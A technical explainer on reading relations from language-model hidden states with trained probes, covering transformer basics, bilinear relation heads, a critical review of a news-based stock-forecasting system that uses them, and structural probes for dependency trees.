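# Reading relations from language-model hidden states with trained probes

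## What a hidden state is and how a probe reads a relation from it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To do this, it turns each piece of the text so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which contain much information that never appears in the output. A second, much smaller model, called a probe, can often use hidden states to predict which noun is the subject of a verb, or whether two companies in a news story are connected, without the language model generating any text. Probing began as a way to study neural networks and flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining the internals of AI models. Engineers have since used probes in practice as relation heads, which are trainable modules that take hidden states and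 return a score or label for pairs of items.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses the example sentence "Mary pushed John", which is short enough to follow all the way through.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. We assume here that each word is one token. The model then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a table learned during training. Older models such as GPT-2 add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, while most newer ones add position information later, inside the attention step. The three vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, according to *Representation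 of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). The largest models use more than ten thousand numbers per vector.

Each layer does two things to the vector x at a given token position. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

x′ = x + attention(x, and the vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another. Attention has several heads that run in parallel. To update "John", a head computes one vector from the position of "John" (the query) and one from each position it may draw on (the keys). It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the weights are 0.2 for "Mary", 0.7 for "pushed" and 0.1 for "John" itself, the head mixes another set of vectors, computed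 from the same positions (the values), in those proportions. It then transforms the mixture with a matrix and adds the result to the vector at "John".

The attention and MLP steps add to a token's vector rather than replace it, so at any depth the vector at "John" is its starting vector plus everything those steps have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. GPT-2-base therefore produces 36 hidden states, or 27,648 numbers, for the three tokens of "Mary pushed John".

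GPT-2 and most of today's large models work from left to right. A mask sets each token's attention weight on every later token to zero, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). The hidden states at "Mary" are therefore identical at every layer in "Mary pushed John" and "Mary pushed the door". The states at "pushed" can combine "Mary" with "pushed", but a hidden state can reflect that Mary pushed John only at "John" or a later token.

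BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words, has no such mask, so each of its states can draw on the whole sentence. Much of the early probing work used BERT or similar models, and its results may not hold for models that have the mask. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of probe on several models and averaged the scores over ten word-labelling tasks. An early left-to-right transformer from OpenAI scored 75.0 and the smaller version of BERT scored 84.1. Liu and colleagues attributed the gap largely to reading direction, although the OpenAI model was also trained on lowercased text, which hurts it at tasks such as spotting names.

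### Training and testing a probe

The simplest probe is linear: it computes only weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state h. To choose among several labels it uses

ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per label and b holds one extra number per label. Each row yields a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With five labels and GPT-2-base, W has 5 × 768 = 3,840 weights.

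To train the probe, researchers run labelled text through the language model, store the hidden states and adjust W and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The language model's own weights don't change, so the model is called frozen. In a typical example, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* trains its probe on parsed newspaper sentences in batches of 20, for at most 40 passes through the data. It uses a second set of sentences to choose which version of the probe to keep and a third to test it. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it for examples outside the probe's training data.

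A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the words it is tested on appeared in its training data. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues probed BERT for hypernymy, the relation of a broader term to a narrower one, such as "bird" to "robin". The probe was right more than 90% of the time when the narrower word had appeared in training, but less than 60% of the time, close to chance, when both words were new. The drop suggests that the probe had mostly learned facts about particular words, so the higher figure alone is weak evidence that BERT represents hypernymy well.

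Freezing the language model also keeps the training from changing the hidden states being studied. *Relational Probing* (Niu, Dolphin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a relation head together with the language model, so errors in the final prediction also change the language model's weights. This is sensible for a system that has to predict something, since the hidden states can adapt to the task. But a good result then shows what the hidden states can hold after such training, and is little evidence of what they held before.

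### Four ways to score a pair

A probe can look in one hidden state for a property of a single item, such as the fact that "Mary" names a person. A relation links two items, such as "pushed" and "Mary", the one who pushed. Tenney and colleagues treat both properties and relations as labels on stretches of text, with one stretch for a property and two for a relation. When a stretch has several tokens, as in "strawberry ice cream", the researcher must first combine their hidden states into one vector. This is called pooling, and it can be a plain average or a weighted one with trained weights.

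A relation also raises questions that a property does not. Liu and colleagues test separately whether two words are related and how they are related. For the first task, they create false pairs by replacing one word of a true pair with a random word from the same sentence. For the second, they use only related pairs. A probe could identify the type of relation well but still be poor at detecting whether two words are related. Relations also differ in direction. Antonymy holds in both directions (if "hot" is the opposite of "cold", "cold" is the opposite of "hot"), while pushing and hypernymy do not, and some methods of scoring a pair cannot represent this difference.

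The most obvious method is to put the two hidden states z_a and z_b end to end and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier is linear, its score is u·z_a + v·z_b, one weighted sum for the first item plus another for the second, which seriously limits the relations it can detect. Suppose Ann is married to Bob, and Cara is married to Dan. The scores for Ann–Bob and Cara–Dan have the same total as those for Ann–Dan and Cara–Bob, because each person contributes the same amount to both totals. No choice of weights can therefore score both real couples above both false ones.

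Tenney and colleagues avoid this problem with a small two-layer network, which can combine numbers from both items before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues keep the probe linear but add a third block to its input, in which each number in z_a is multiplied by the corresponding number in z_b. Cao and colleagues have a different objection to joining the vectors, which is that the joined vector belongs to a space of pairs rather than the language model's own word space. They think this may partly explain why earlier studies found no general geometry for hypernymy.

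**Measuring a distance.** A second method multiplies both vectors by a trained matrix B and measures how far apart they end up:

distance² = ‖B(z_a − z_b)‖²

The projection matters because hidden states hold much besides the relation in question, and two words may be close in the relevant respect but far apart overall. The structural probe for parse trees, introduced by Hewitt and Manning in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), uses this form. Swapping a and b flips the sign of their difference, and squaring removes the sign, so a distance can show that two words are linked but not which way the link runs. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the distance also does not show what kind of link it is.

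**A bilinear form.** The third method places a matrix between the two vectors:

score(a → b) = z_aᵀ W z_b

The entry of W in row i and column j is the weight on the i-th number of z_a times the j-th number of z_b, so every number in one hidden state can interact with every number in the other. Suppose z_a = (1, 0), z_b = (0, 1), and W has the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Multiplying W by z_b gives (2, 0), and the dot product of z_a with that is 2, which is the score from a to b. Multiplying W by z_a gives (0, −1), and the dot product of z_b with that is −1, which is the score from b to a. A logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.27, so the relation probably holds from a to b and probably not from b to a. The squared distance between the two vectors is 2 in either order.

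W can also represent a symmetric relation. If the second row were (2, 0), both scores would be 2. Flipping W over its diagonal gives the inverse relation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this property in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained language models on invented family trees and tested whether the flipped matrix for "husband" could pick out wives.

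They also tried simpler forms on the same models. In one model, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while a fixed offset from one person's vector to the other's and a linear map between them both stayed near or below the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing. So a relation can be decodable with one form of score and look absent with another. The comparison was uneven, though, because each hidden state had 896 numbers, which gave the bilinear probe 802,816 weights for each relation and the offset only 896.

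Niu and colleagues keep the matrix small by first shrinking each company's vector to 128 or 256 numbers. With 128, the matrix has 16,384 weights. They then stack the vectors into a matrix Z and compute Z W Zᵀ, which gives the scores for all pairs in both directions at once. Zhang and colleagues show that the score an attention head uses to compare two positions is also a bilinear form in the positions' residual-stream vectors. A model might therefore compare two items in the same way, though this is only a guess.

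Attention moves information between positions, so the hidden state at "John" may already contain what happened between Mary and John. If it does, an ordinary linear probe on that one vector is enough to read the relation. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the model it examines, a token's residual stream carries information about the entity being described and, in a largely separate part of the vector space, about the previous entity.

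Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, probe at the position just before the second of two names. With five candidate relations, where guessing would give 20% accuracy, their linear probes reached about 90% in four models. The probes took as input the separate contributions that attention heads make to the hidden state, rather than the whole state. Because the words that settle a relation sometimes come after the second name, where the left-to-right mask would hide them, the prompt first shows the model the whole sentence with the names blanked out. The model then writes the sentence again with the names filled in.

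When a text mentions many people or companies, the label "child" read from a single vector at some position does not identify whose child is meant, unless the set-up has already fixed the pair.

### Asking for the relations in words

A more familiar way to get relations out of a language model is to prompt it to list every related pair in the text. Ordinary software can then parse the answer into a table or graph. Prompting needs few or no labelled examples, and the answer can include relations that nobody listed in advance, whereas a probe needs training data and has a fixed set of outputs.

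The written answer also has drawbacks. The model produces it one token at a time, with a fresh computation for each. It may break the required format, and someone has to match the names in it to the right entities. Niu and colleagues also stress that a string of text breaks the chain of calculation, so errors in a later stage, such as a forecast based on the graph, cannot directly improve the extraction. A relation head needs only one pass over the input and returns numbers in a fixed layout, through which those errors can flow back.

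The two methods also differ as evidence. A written answer comes from the language model's own weights, while a probe's answer comes partly from weights trained on the correct labels, which may themselves work out part of the answer. Suppose a probe takes the hidden states of "Mary" and "pushed" and correctly labels Mary as the pusher. The states might hold that role, or they might hold only each word's identity and place in the sentence, and the probe might have learned that the name before the verb is usually the one who acts. Sentences such as "John was pushed by Mary" would expose that shortcut, but there may be others that nobody thinks to test.

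Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a hidden state from one that is merely computable from it. The more flexible the probe, the harder the two are to tell apart. But a weak probe's failures are ambiguous, because either the information is missing or the probe lacks the capacity to extract it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, give some idea of how much a probe can learn by itself. Even with a careful split between training and test data, however, high accuracy on new examples does not show whether the relation is in the model or the probe computes it.

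## Evidence from a working system: company links read from financial news

Share prices of connected companies tend to move together, sometimes with a delay. If a carmaker cuts production, shares in its parts suppliers may fall over the following days, so a forecaster who knows which companies supply it has a small advantage. Because fixed lists of connections, such as industry groupings, go out of date, some researchers build a new graph of companies from the news every day. The simplest rule is to link two companies whenever an article mentions both.

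*Relational Probing* (Niu et al., April 2026) replaces this rule with a relation head that reads a language model's hidden states. The system forecasts share prices slightly better with the resulting links than with co-mentions. It is much less clear whether the links are relations that the language model extracted from the news.

### From an article to a graph

For each article, the language model receives a prompt containing a list of stock tickers (short codes such as AAPL for Apple), a question about whether these stocks are connected and may influence each other, and then the article's text. The system reads the model's final-layer hidden states rather than a written answer, and stacks them into a matrix H with one row of d numbers for each token in the prompt.

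The relation head also holds a vector of d numbers for each company, called a company embedding. These vectors belong to the head, not to the language model, and they change during training. Stacked together, they form a matrix E. Each company embedding attends to the hidden states in much the same way as one token attends to others inside a transformer:

E′ = softmax( (E W_Q)(H W_K)ᵀ / √d ) H W_V

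The three W matrices are trained. Suppose an article reports that Apple will buy chips from Qualcomm. Apple's row of E′ is an average of the transformed hidden states, weighted by how well Apple's embedding matches each token. If training has gone well, Apple's row might draw mostly on the tokens about the purchase, and Qualcomm's on the tokens about the sale.

The head then shrinks each row and scores every pair of companies with the bilinear form described earlier:

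Z = LayerNorm(E′ W_proj)

S = LayerNorm(Z W Zᵀ)

LayerNorm rescales a set of numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a trained scale and shift. The dataset has 431 companies, so S has 185,761 entries for each article, even if the article names only two.

To build each day's graph, the system adds up the score matrices of all that day's articles and applies LayerNorm again. It keeps a link wherever the resulting score exceeds 0.5 and uses that score as the link's weight.

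The normalisation makes the scores relative. Leaving aside the trained scale and shift, a score of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above average, and if the scores were normally distributed, about 31% of pairs would pass. So the head may produce a dense graph even on a day when the news contains hardly any relations.

### From the graph to a forecast

Price data enter separately. An LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each stock's recent trading history into a vector. A graph attention network, or GAT, then updates each company's vector by mixing in those of its neighbours in the graph:

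h_u′ = σ( Σ_v α_uv · w_uv · h_v )

Here w_uv is the link weight from the news and σ is a nonlinear function. The attention weight α_uv depends on the current vectors of companies u and v, and these weights sum to 1 over all of u's neighbours. A linear classifier then converts the company's vector into probabilities that its stock will go down, stay about the same or go up on the next trading day. A move counts as up or down only if it exceeds one standard deviation of that stock's daily returns.

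Training compares these probabilities with what the stock did. The error is propagated back through the GAT and the relation head into the language model, updating all three together. Because the 0.5 threshold is a jump with no usable slope, the error signal can reach the head only through the weights of links that pass the threshold.

No step of this training uses labelled relations, such as Qualcomm supplying Apple. The head learns to produce whichever links reduce the forecasting error. A link from company A to company B means roughly that B's price history helped to predict A's next move. The links have no type, such as supplier or competitor, and the training does not penalise a link between companies that have no dealings with each other if it helps the forecast.

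### Results on about 24 days of trading

For *Evaluating Financial Relational Graphs*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected Yahoo Finance news from September 2022 to October 2023 on 431 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They downloaded eight items per stock per day, each labelled with the companies it concerns. The period has 236 trading days, split 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the test set covers about 24 days.

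Niu and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family of language models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. As a baseline, they trained the same GAT on a graph of co-mentions, with the same data split and training objective. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Source of the graph | Accuracy | Macro F1 | MCC | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (always guess "neutral") | 0.6777 | 0.2693 | 0.0000 | 0.5000 |
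| Co-mentions | 0.4471 | 0.2831 | 0.0143 | 0.5232 |
| Relation head, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5339 | 0.3171 | 0.0312 | 0.5488 |
| Relation head, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5664 | 0.3221 | 0.0435 | 0.5513 |
| Relation head, Qwen3-4B | 0.5705 | 0.3272 | 0.0562 | 0.5571 |

The most accurate forecaster in the table always predicts "neutral", which is correct for 67.77% of the test cases. The trained systems are less accurate because their training objective weights errors on up or down days five times as heavily as errors on neutral days. This pushes them to predict large moves, and those predictions are often wrong.

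It is harder to score well on the other three measures by guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, each of which combines the share of that class's cases the system finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Always guessing "neutral" earns 0.81 on that class and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.27. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a correlation between predicted and actual labels, which is 0 for uninformative guesses and 1 for perfect ones. AUC measures ranking. For a given class, it is the chance that the system assigns a higher probability of that class to a case that belongs to it than to one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

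The relation head beats co-mentions on all of these measures, and larger models do better than smaller ones. MCC rises by 0.0123 with the first increase in model size and by 0.0127 with the second. Niu and colleagues describe the gains from size as diminishing, but this is true only relative to the first jump, from co-mentions to the smallest model.

All the scores are close to chance, though, which is normal for next-day share prices. The test set is also small, with roughly 10,000 cases from about 24 days and 431 stocks. Even if those cases were independent, the sampling error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.01, and they are far from independent because most stocks rise and fall with the market. The smallest model's lead over co-mentions is 0.017. The results table has no error bars, and five runs on the same 24 days would not measure this kind of uncertainty. The consistent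 ordering is encouraging, but it might change in a different month.

The baseline may also be somewhat weak. In 2024, Niu and colleagues got a macro F1 of 0.298 from a co-mention graph on the same dataset when they required more than one shared article per day for a link. Against that figure, the smallest model's lead would shrink from 0.034 to 0.019, and the largest model's from 0.044 to 0.029.

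A more basic gap is the lack of a run without a graph. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *NGAT*, tested several graph networks on this news dataset and on a collection of tweets. The study's two tasks were to predict the direction of returns and their volatility. Only their own new network beat a plain LSTM at every forecasting horizon on both tasks. On the news data, the LSTM correctly predicted whether the next day's return would be higher than the current day's 75.69% of the time, compared with 75.82% for a GAT with co-mention links. If a graph adds this little, some of the difference between two graphs could come from how much each one disturbs the forecast. Comparisons with an LSTM alone and with a random graph that has as many links as the learned one would show how much the choice of links matters.

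### Other heads and other inputs

Niu and colleagues also compared three versions of the relation head. In the Full version, which is the one described so far, every company attends to every article. In the Limited version, only the companies that an article mentions attend to it. The Pooling version has no attention step. It averages all the hidden states into one vector, applies two different linear transformations to it and takes the dot product of the results. To produce a separate score for each pair of companies, the transformations must contain separate weights for each company.

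| Graph | Macro F1 | MCC | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full head | 0.3171–0.3272 | 0.0312–0.0562 | 0.5488–0.5571 |
| Limited head | 0.3022–0.3066 | 0.0038–0.0142 | 0.5071–0.5124 |
| Pooling head | 0.1798–0.2458 | 0.0061–0.0105 | 0.5457–0.5490 |
| Co-mentions | 0.2831 | 0.0143 | 0.5232 |

(The ranges cover the three model sizes.)

Niu and colleagues conclude that both attention heads outperform Pooling and that relations therefore require more than averaging. Both heads do outperform Pooling on accuracy and macro F1, but on AUC, Pooling clearly beats Limited and nearly matches Full. With the smallest model, Pooling's AUC is slightly higher than Full's, 0.5490 to 0.5488.

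A system can have a decent AUC and still assign poor labels, because AUC depends only on how it ranks the cases, while accuracy and macro F1 depend on which label it picks. A system that predicts far too many large moves can still rank stocks fairly well, and adjusting its cut-offs might recover most of the lost accuracy and macro F1. The Pooling result therefore suggests that the system can get much of the ranking information without locating the part of the article relevant to each company.

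The Limited head's results are more worrying because it stays closest to the idea of reading relations from an article. Its AUC is barely above chance and lower than plain co-mentions achieve, and its MCC is no better than theirs. Most of the advantage appears only when an article can also create links to companies it does not mention. This is possibly because the Full graph is denser, so each stock's forecast can draw on the recent prices of much of the market. That explanation is a guess, but the random graph with the same number of links would also test it.

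Niu and colleagues argue instead that one day's news contains only part of the information that moves prices, and that the Full head can partly compensate for what is missing. Their derivation assumes this compensation without proving it. Even if they are right, the extra links have to come from somewhere other than the article.

In the main set-up, the head receives only the hidden states of the prompt. A further comparison tests a version in which it also receives the hidden states of an answer that the language model generates.

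| Model | Macro F1, prompt only | Macro F1, with answer | MCC, prompt only | MCC, with answer | AUC, prompt only | AUC, with answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3171 | 0.3204 | 0.0312 | 0.0256 | 0.5488 | 0.5467 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3221 | 0.3008 | 0.0435 | 0.0173 | 0.5513 | 0.5449 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3272 | 0.3247 | 0.0562 | 0.0410 | 0.5571 | 0.5600 |

Using the generated tokens does not consistently improve the scores. It slightly raises macro F1 for the smallest model and AUC for the largest, but lowers the other scores in the table. It also makes the system tens of times slower. Reading the prompt alone is therefore the sensible choice for this system. Other studies have compared token positions more systematically, using relations whose correct answers are known.

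### Where the links could come from

A useful link between Apple and Qualcomm might come from a relation that the article states and the language model has represented. It could also come from the language model's general knowledge, the company embeddings, or changes that training made to the language model.

The company embeddings affect the scores only by deciding which tokens each company attends to, but the head can still store a fixed link between two companies that doesn't depend on the article. The prompt always opens with the same instruction, and because Qwen3 reads from left to right, the hidden states at those opening tokens are identical for every article. An embedding that learns to attend to them gives its company the same vector every day. The raw score between two such companies would then be the same whatever the news was.

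Whether this happens in practice is unknown, but such links could well be useful. *GAPNet* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to build a stock graph from prices and forecasting error, without text. Starting from random links, it earned a simulated annual return of 49% on NASDAQ stocks in 2017. The best of eleven ready-made graphs, which used industries, Wikipedia-based links and price similarity, earned 45%. These simulations leave out trading costs and use a different forecasting model, so the returns are not direct evidence about *Relational Probing*. They do show that a forecasting objective can produce helpful links without text.

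A simple control would be to give the trained system articles from the wrong day, or blank ones. If the forecasts barely changed, the links could not depend much on the news. Measuring how much the graph changes from one day to the next would also help.

**The model's general knowledge.** Language models contain a good deal of information about large companies before they are given any article. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Stock Relationship Graphs with LLMs*, Zhou, Costa Sperb and Ma (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to list related companies for each member of the S&P 500, without supplying any text, and obtained a graph of 12,800 links in 13 categories. When one of their two graph networks used this graph, a portfolio of its ten top-ranked stocks gained 35% over the test period, compared with 30% using a standard industry classification and 26% using links from the Wikidata knowledge base. That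 network also did best with GPT-4o-mini's graph on the other measures.

Links of this kind are real knowledge about companies, and a relation head that extracts them is useful, but they differ from relations read in the day's news. Qwen3's original training text may also include accounts of the weeks that the system has to forecast, because Qwen3 dates from 2025 and the whole news dataset ends in 2023. A test on news from after Qwen3's release would rule this out. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution with GPT-4o-mini by starting their test in October 2023, when the model's knowledge ends.

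Joint training obscures what Qwen3's hidden states contained beforehand, and it is unclear how much of the model changed. Niu and colleagues define a small language model as one that they can train, together with the head and the GAT, on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. But ordinary training of 4 billion weights with Adam, the optimiser they used, takes about 32 GB even at two bytes per number: 8 GB for the weights, 8 GB for their gradients and 16 GB for Adam's two running averages. The largest run presumably used a memory-saving method that they do not describe.

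The evaluation lacks a simple control in which Qwen3 is frozen and only the head and the GAT are trained. If the frozen version forecast just as well, the useful information would have been available in the hidden states from the start. If it did much worse, the system would be better described as a language model retrained to forecast prices than as a probe. Even this control would not show how much the head computes by itself, which is a general problem with probes.

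These possibilities would be easier to tell apart if someone examined the links directly. In their 2026 paper, Niu and colleagues judge the links only by the forecasts. The same group warned in 2024 that this can mislead, because a strong forecasting model may hide the defects of a poor graph. They proposed four checks that do not need a forecasting model. One tests whether the correlation between two companies' returns shifts more around the time a link appears than it does for unlinked companies. The checks ranked the most permissive co-mention graph first, while the forecasts favoured a stricter one. The 2026 paper reports none of the four checks, and they would be only a partial answer because they test links against prices, not business facts.

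In *LENS* (Zhou, Ma and Costa Sperb, 2026), three annotators directly checked 120 company relations that a language model had written out, using web searches to settle disagreements. By a relaxed standard, 91.1% of the sampled relations in the system's default graph were correct. A strict standard gave lower shares, 36.7% in the third of relations with the lowest reliability scores and 76.7% in the third with the highest. The reliability score combines how often a relation turned up in five runs with the model's stated confidence.

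Annotators could sort a sample of links from *Relational Probing* into those that the day's articles state, those that are true but absent from the articles, and those with no apparent basis. A few hundred links would be enough, and I think we would learn more about relation reading from this than from raising AUC by another point. Because the head doesn't label its links by type, annotators would have to decide what counts as a connection, and they would probably disagree fairly often. The *LENS* annotators agreed only moderately even with named relation types.

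### The missing comparison with a model that writes

*Relational Probing* argues partly against prompting a language model to write out relations, which Niu and colleagues consider slow and hard to connect to a forecasting system. However, their experiments don't include a prompting system for comparison. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference site mentions a "prompting-based baseline", but the results in the paper compare the relation head only with co-mentions. The version that reads generated tokens isn't a prompting baseline either, because it never treats the model's written answer as the result.

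*ChatGPT Informed Graph Neural Network for Stock Movement Prediction* (2023) provides a suitable baseline. In it, ChatGPT identifies the companies that a day's headlines will affect, and a graph network uses the resulting links to forecast prices. The fairest test would have the same Qwen3 model write out related pairs from the same articles and pass them to the same GAT. The test should include both the original Qwen3 and a version fine-tuned for the task, since the relation head also benefits from training.

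The closest available evidence comes from outside finance. *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* (Gajo, Rosati and colleagues, 2026) compares four generative models with a small parser. The parser adds at most 14 million trained weights to a frozen BERT model with 110 million, and scores pairs of words with a function closely related to the bilinear form. The generative models have 7 to 70 billion weights and write the relations as structured text after fine-tuning.

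For each dataset, the table gives the best F1 score of any generating model and the score of the parser's best configuration. A relation counts as correct only if both items and the relation type match.

| Dataset | Mean relations per text | Best generating model | Parser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoNLL04 (short news texts) | 1.4 | 0.717 | 0.668 |
| ADE (drug side effects) | 1.6 | 0.836 | 0.697 |
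| SciERC (scientific texts) | 2.4 | 0.444 | 0.351 |
| enEWT (grammar of web texts) | 17.8 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| SciDTB (scientific abstracts) | 23.4 | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| ERFGC (recipes) | 49.2 | 0.606 | 0.713 |

The generating models perform better than the parser on texts with few relations and worse on texts with many. Gajo and colleagues put the crossover at about 18 relations per text, but none of the datasets averages between 2.4 and 17.8, so it could lie anywhere in that range.

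The datasets also differ in more than the number of relations. In enEWT and SciDTB the relations are grammatical or structural links, which this type of parser was designed to find, and the parser received the correct part-of-speech tags as input. The recipes are better evidence, since their links connect ingredients, tools and actions. Qwen3-14B's F1 score fell markedly as the number of relations in a recipe rose (a correlation of −0.64, against −0.21 for the parser). On SciDTB, though, the two correlations were almost the same. Gajo and colleagues suspect that the formatting in a long written answer pushes related words far apart and disturbs the model's attention, but they did not test this.

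Much of the parser's success comes from its trained part. Its simplest configuration omits the recurrent layers that combine information across words again after BERT. This version scored 0.692 on enEWT and 0.785 on SciDTB, well below the best generating models, though its 0.630 on the recipes was still higher than theirs. Even with a frozen language model, a good extraction system can therefore depend heavily on the processing applied to the hidden states.

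These results don't strongly favour either method for company news. The short news texts in CoNLL04 are the nearest match, and the best generating model was slightly ahead on them. A typical article about two or three companies probably contains few relations, so I expect a fine-tuned generating model to find them about as well as a relation head does. This could be different for long market reports that mention dozens of companies.

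The case for the relation head is stronger on speed. Gajo and colleagues note that a generating model may need thousands of passes to write a large graph, while the parser needs one. Running their generating models on the test data took three to six hours, while a complete training run of the parser took about ten minutes on older hardware. *GLiNER-Relex* (Stepanov, Lukashov and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that finds the items in a text and scores pairs of them from an encoder's hidden states in a single pass. This system also shows that a relation head can accept new relation types at run time, because the user writes the relation names into the input and the model compares each pair with the hidden states of those names.

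The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up, though. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) reports that the generating model GoLLIE ran faster than the study's own extractor when it used different serving software. "Tens of times slower" fairly describes what Niu and colleagues measured on their own system, but a well-optimised generating model might narrow the gap considerably.

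## Decoding experiments on sentence structure

Nobody has a list of the correct links between companies on a given day, so Niu and colleagues had to judge their relation head by its forecasts. Researchers can test a probe for grammar more directly, link by link, because linguists have marked by hand how the words relate to each other in many thousands of sentences. These experiments also keep the language model frozen, so training the probe cannot add grammatical information to the model's hidden states.

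### Dependency trees

The annotations are usually dependency trees. Every word except one, the root, depends on another word, its head. In "The cat sleeps", "The" depends on "cat", and "cat" depends on "sleeps", which is the root. Each link has a direction, from head to dependent, and a type. Here, "The" is the determiner of "cat", and "cat" is the subject of "sleeps".

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other. It is 1 for "The" and "cat", 1 for "cat" and "sleeps", and 2 for "The" and "sleeps".

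Tree distance can be very different from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the first of these experiments, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" in the text but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is six words away but only one link. A system that relied on word order alone might conclude that the store had run out of food.

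The distances also determine the tree, except for the direction and type of each link, because joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds it.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning used this fact in 2019 to test whether a language model's hidden states contain parse trees. Their structural probe uses the squared distance described earlier, ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖², as its estimate of the tree distance. Training adjusts B to minimise

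loss = Σ_sentences (1/n²) Σ_i,j | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where d(i, j) is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

Suppose that B sends the three words of "The cat sleeps" to these points in a plane:

- "The": (0, 0)
- "cat": (1, 0)
- "sleeps": (1, 1)

The squared distance from "The" to "cat" is 1, from "cat" to "sleeps" is 1, and from "The" to "sleeps" is 1² + 1² = 2. All three match the distances in the tree, so the loss is zero.

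The researchers turn the distances into a tree by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs of words from closest to farthest and keep each link unless it would close a loop. In this example, the method keeps "The"–"cat" and "cat"–"sleeps", which connect all the words.

The spanning tree can be correct even when the predicted distances are wrong. If B sent "sleeps" to (2, 0) instead, the squared distance from "The" to "sleeps" would be 4 rather than 2 and the loss would be 4/9, but the spanning tree would be the same. Hewitt and Manning therefore report both the share of links in the spanning tree that are correct and the rank correlation between true and predicted distances over all pairs.

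Squaring the distances allows any tree to fit perfectly if each link gets its own direction at right angles to the rest, so a sentence of 30 words needs only 29 directions. With plain distances, the three words would have to lie on a straight line, and a word with three neighbours could not be placed at all, because each neighbour would have to sit exactly opposite both of the others. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason open, but this geometry is probably part of it. In their experiments, projecting to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024.

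### Scores and baselines

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences, using BERT and ELMo. ELMo is a 2018 model built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning compared both models with four baselines that should contain useful information about the words but no parse trees.

| Source of the distances | Correct links | Rank correlation |
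| --- | --- | --- |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

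Linking each word to the next gets almost half the links right because English words often stand beside their heads, so a score of 50% would mean very little. The best baseline for judging the models is the untrained network, a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's but with random weights. It mixes information between words without having learned how, and the probe still gets 59.8% of the links right. BERT-large scores about 23 points more, and this difference is the evidence that training a language model makes trees easier to read.

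The scores don't measure all the grammatical information in the hidden states. A more flexible probe would almost certainly parse better, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge. Even an equally small parser got more links right than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages tested in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020). But a parser only has to pick out the right links, while the structural probe has to get the distance between every pair of words right using a single projection, so the probe's success supports a more specific claim about how the hidden states are arranged.

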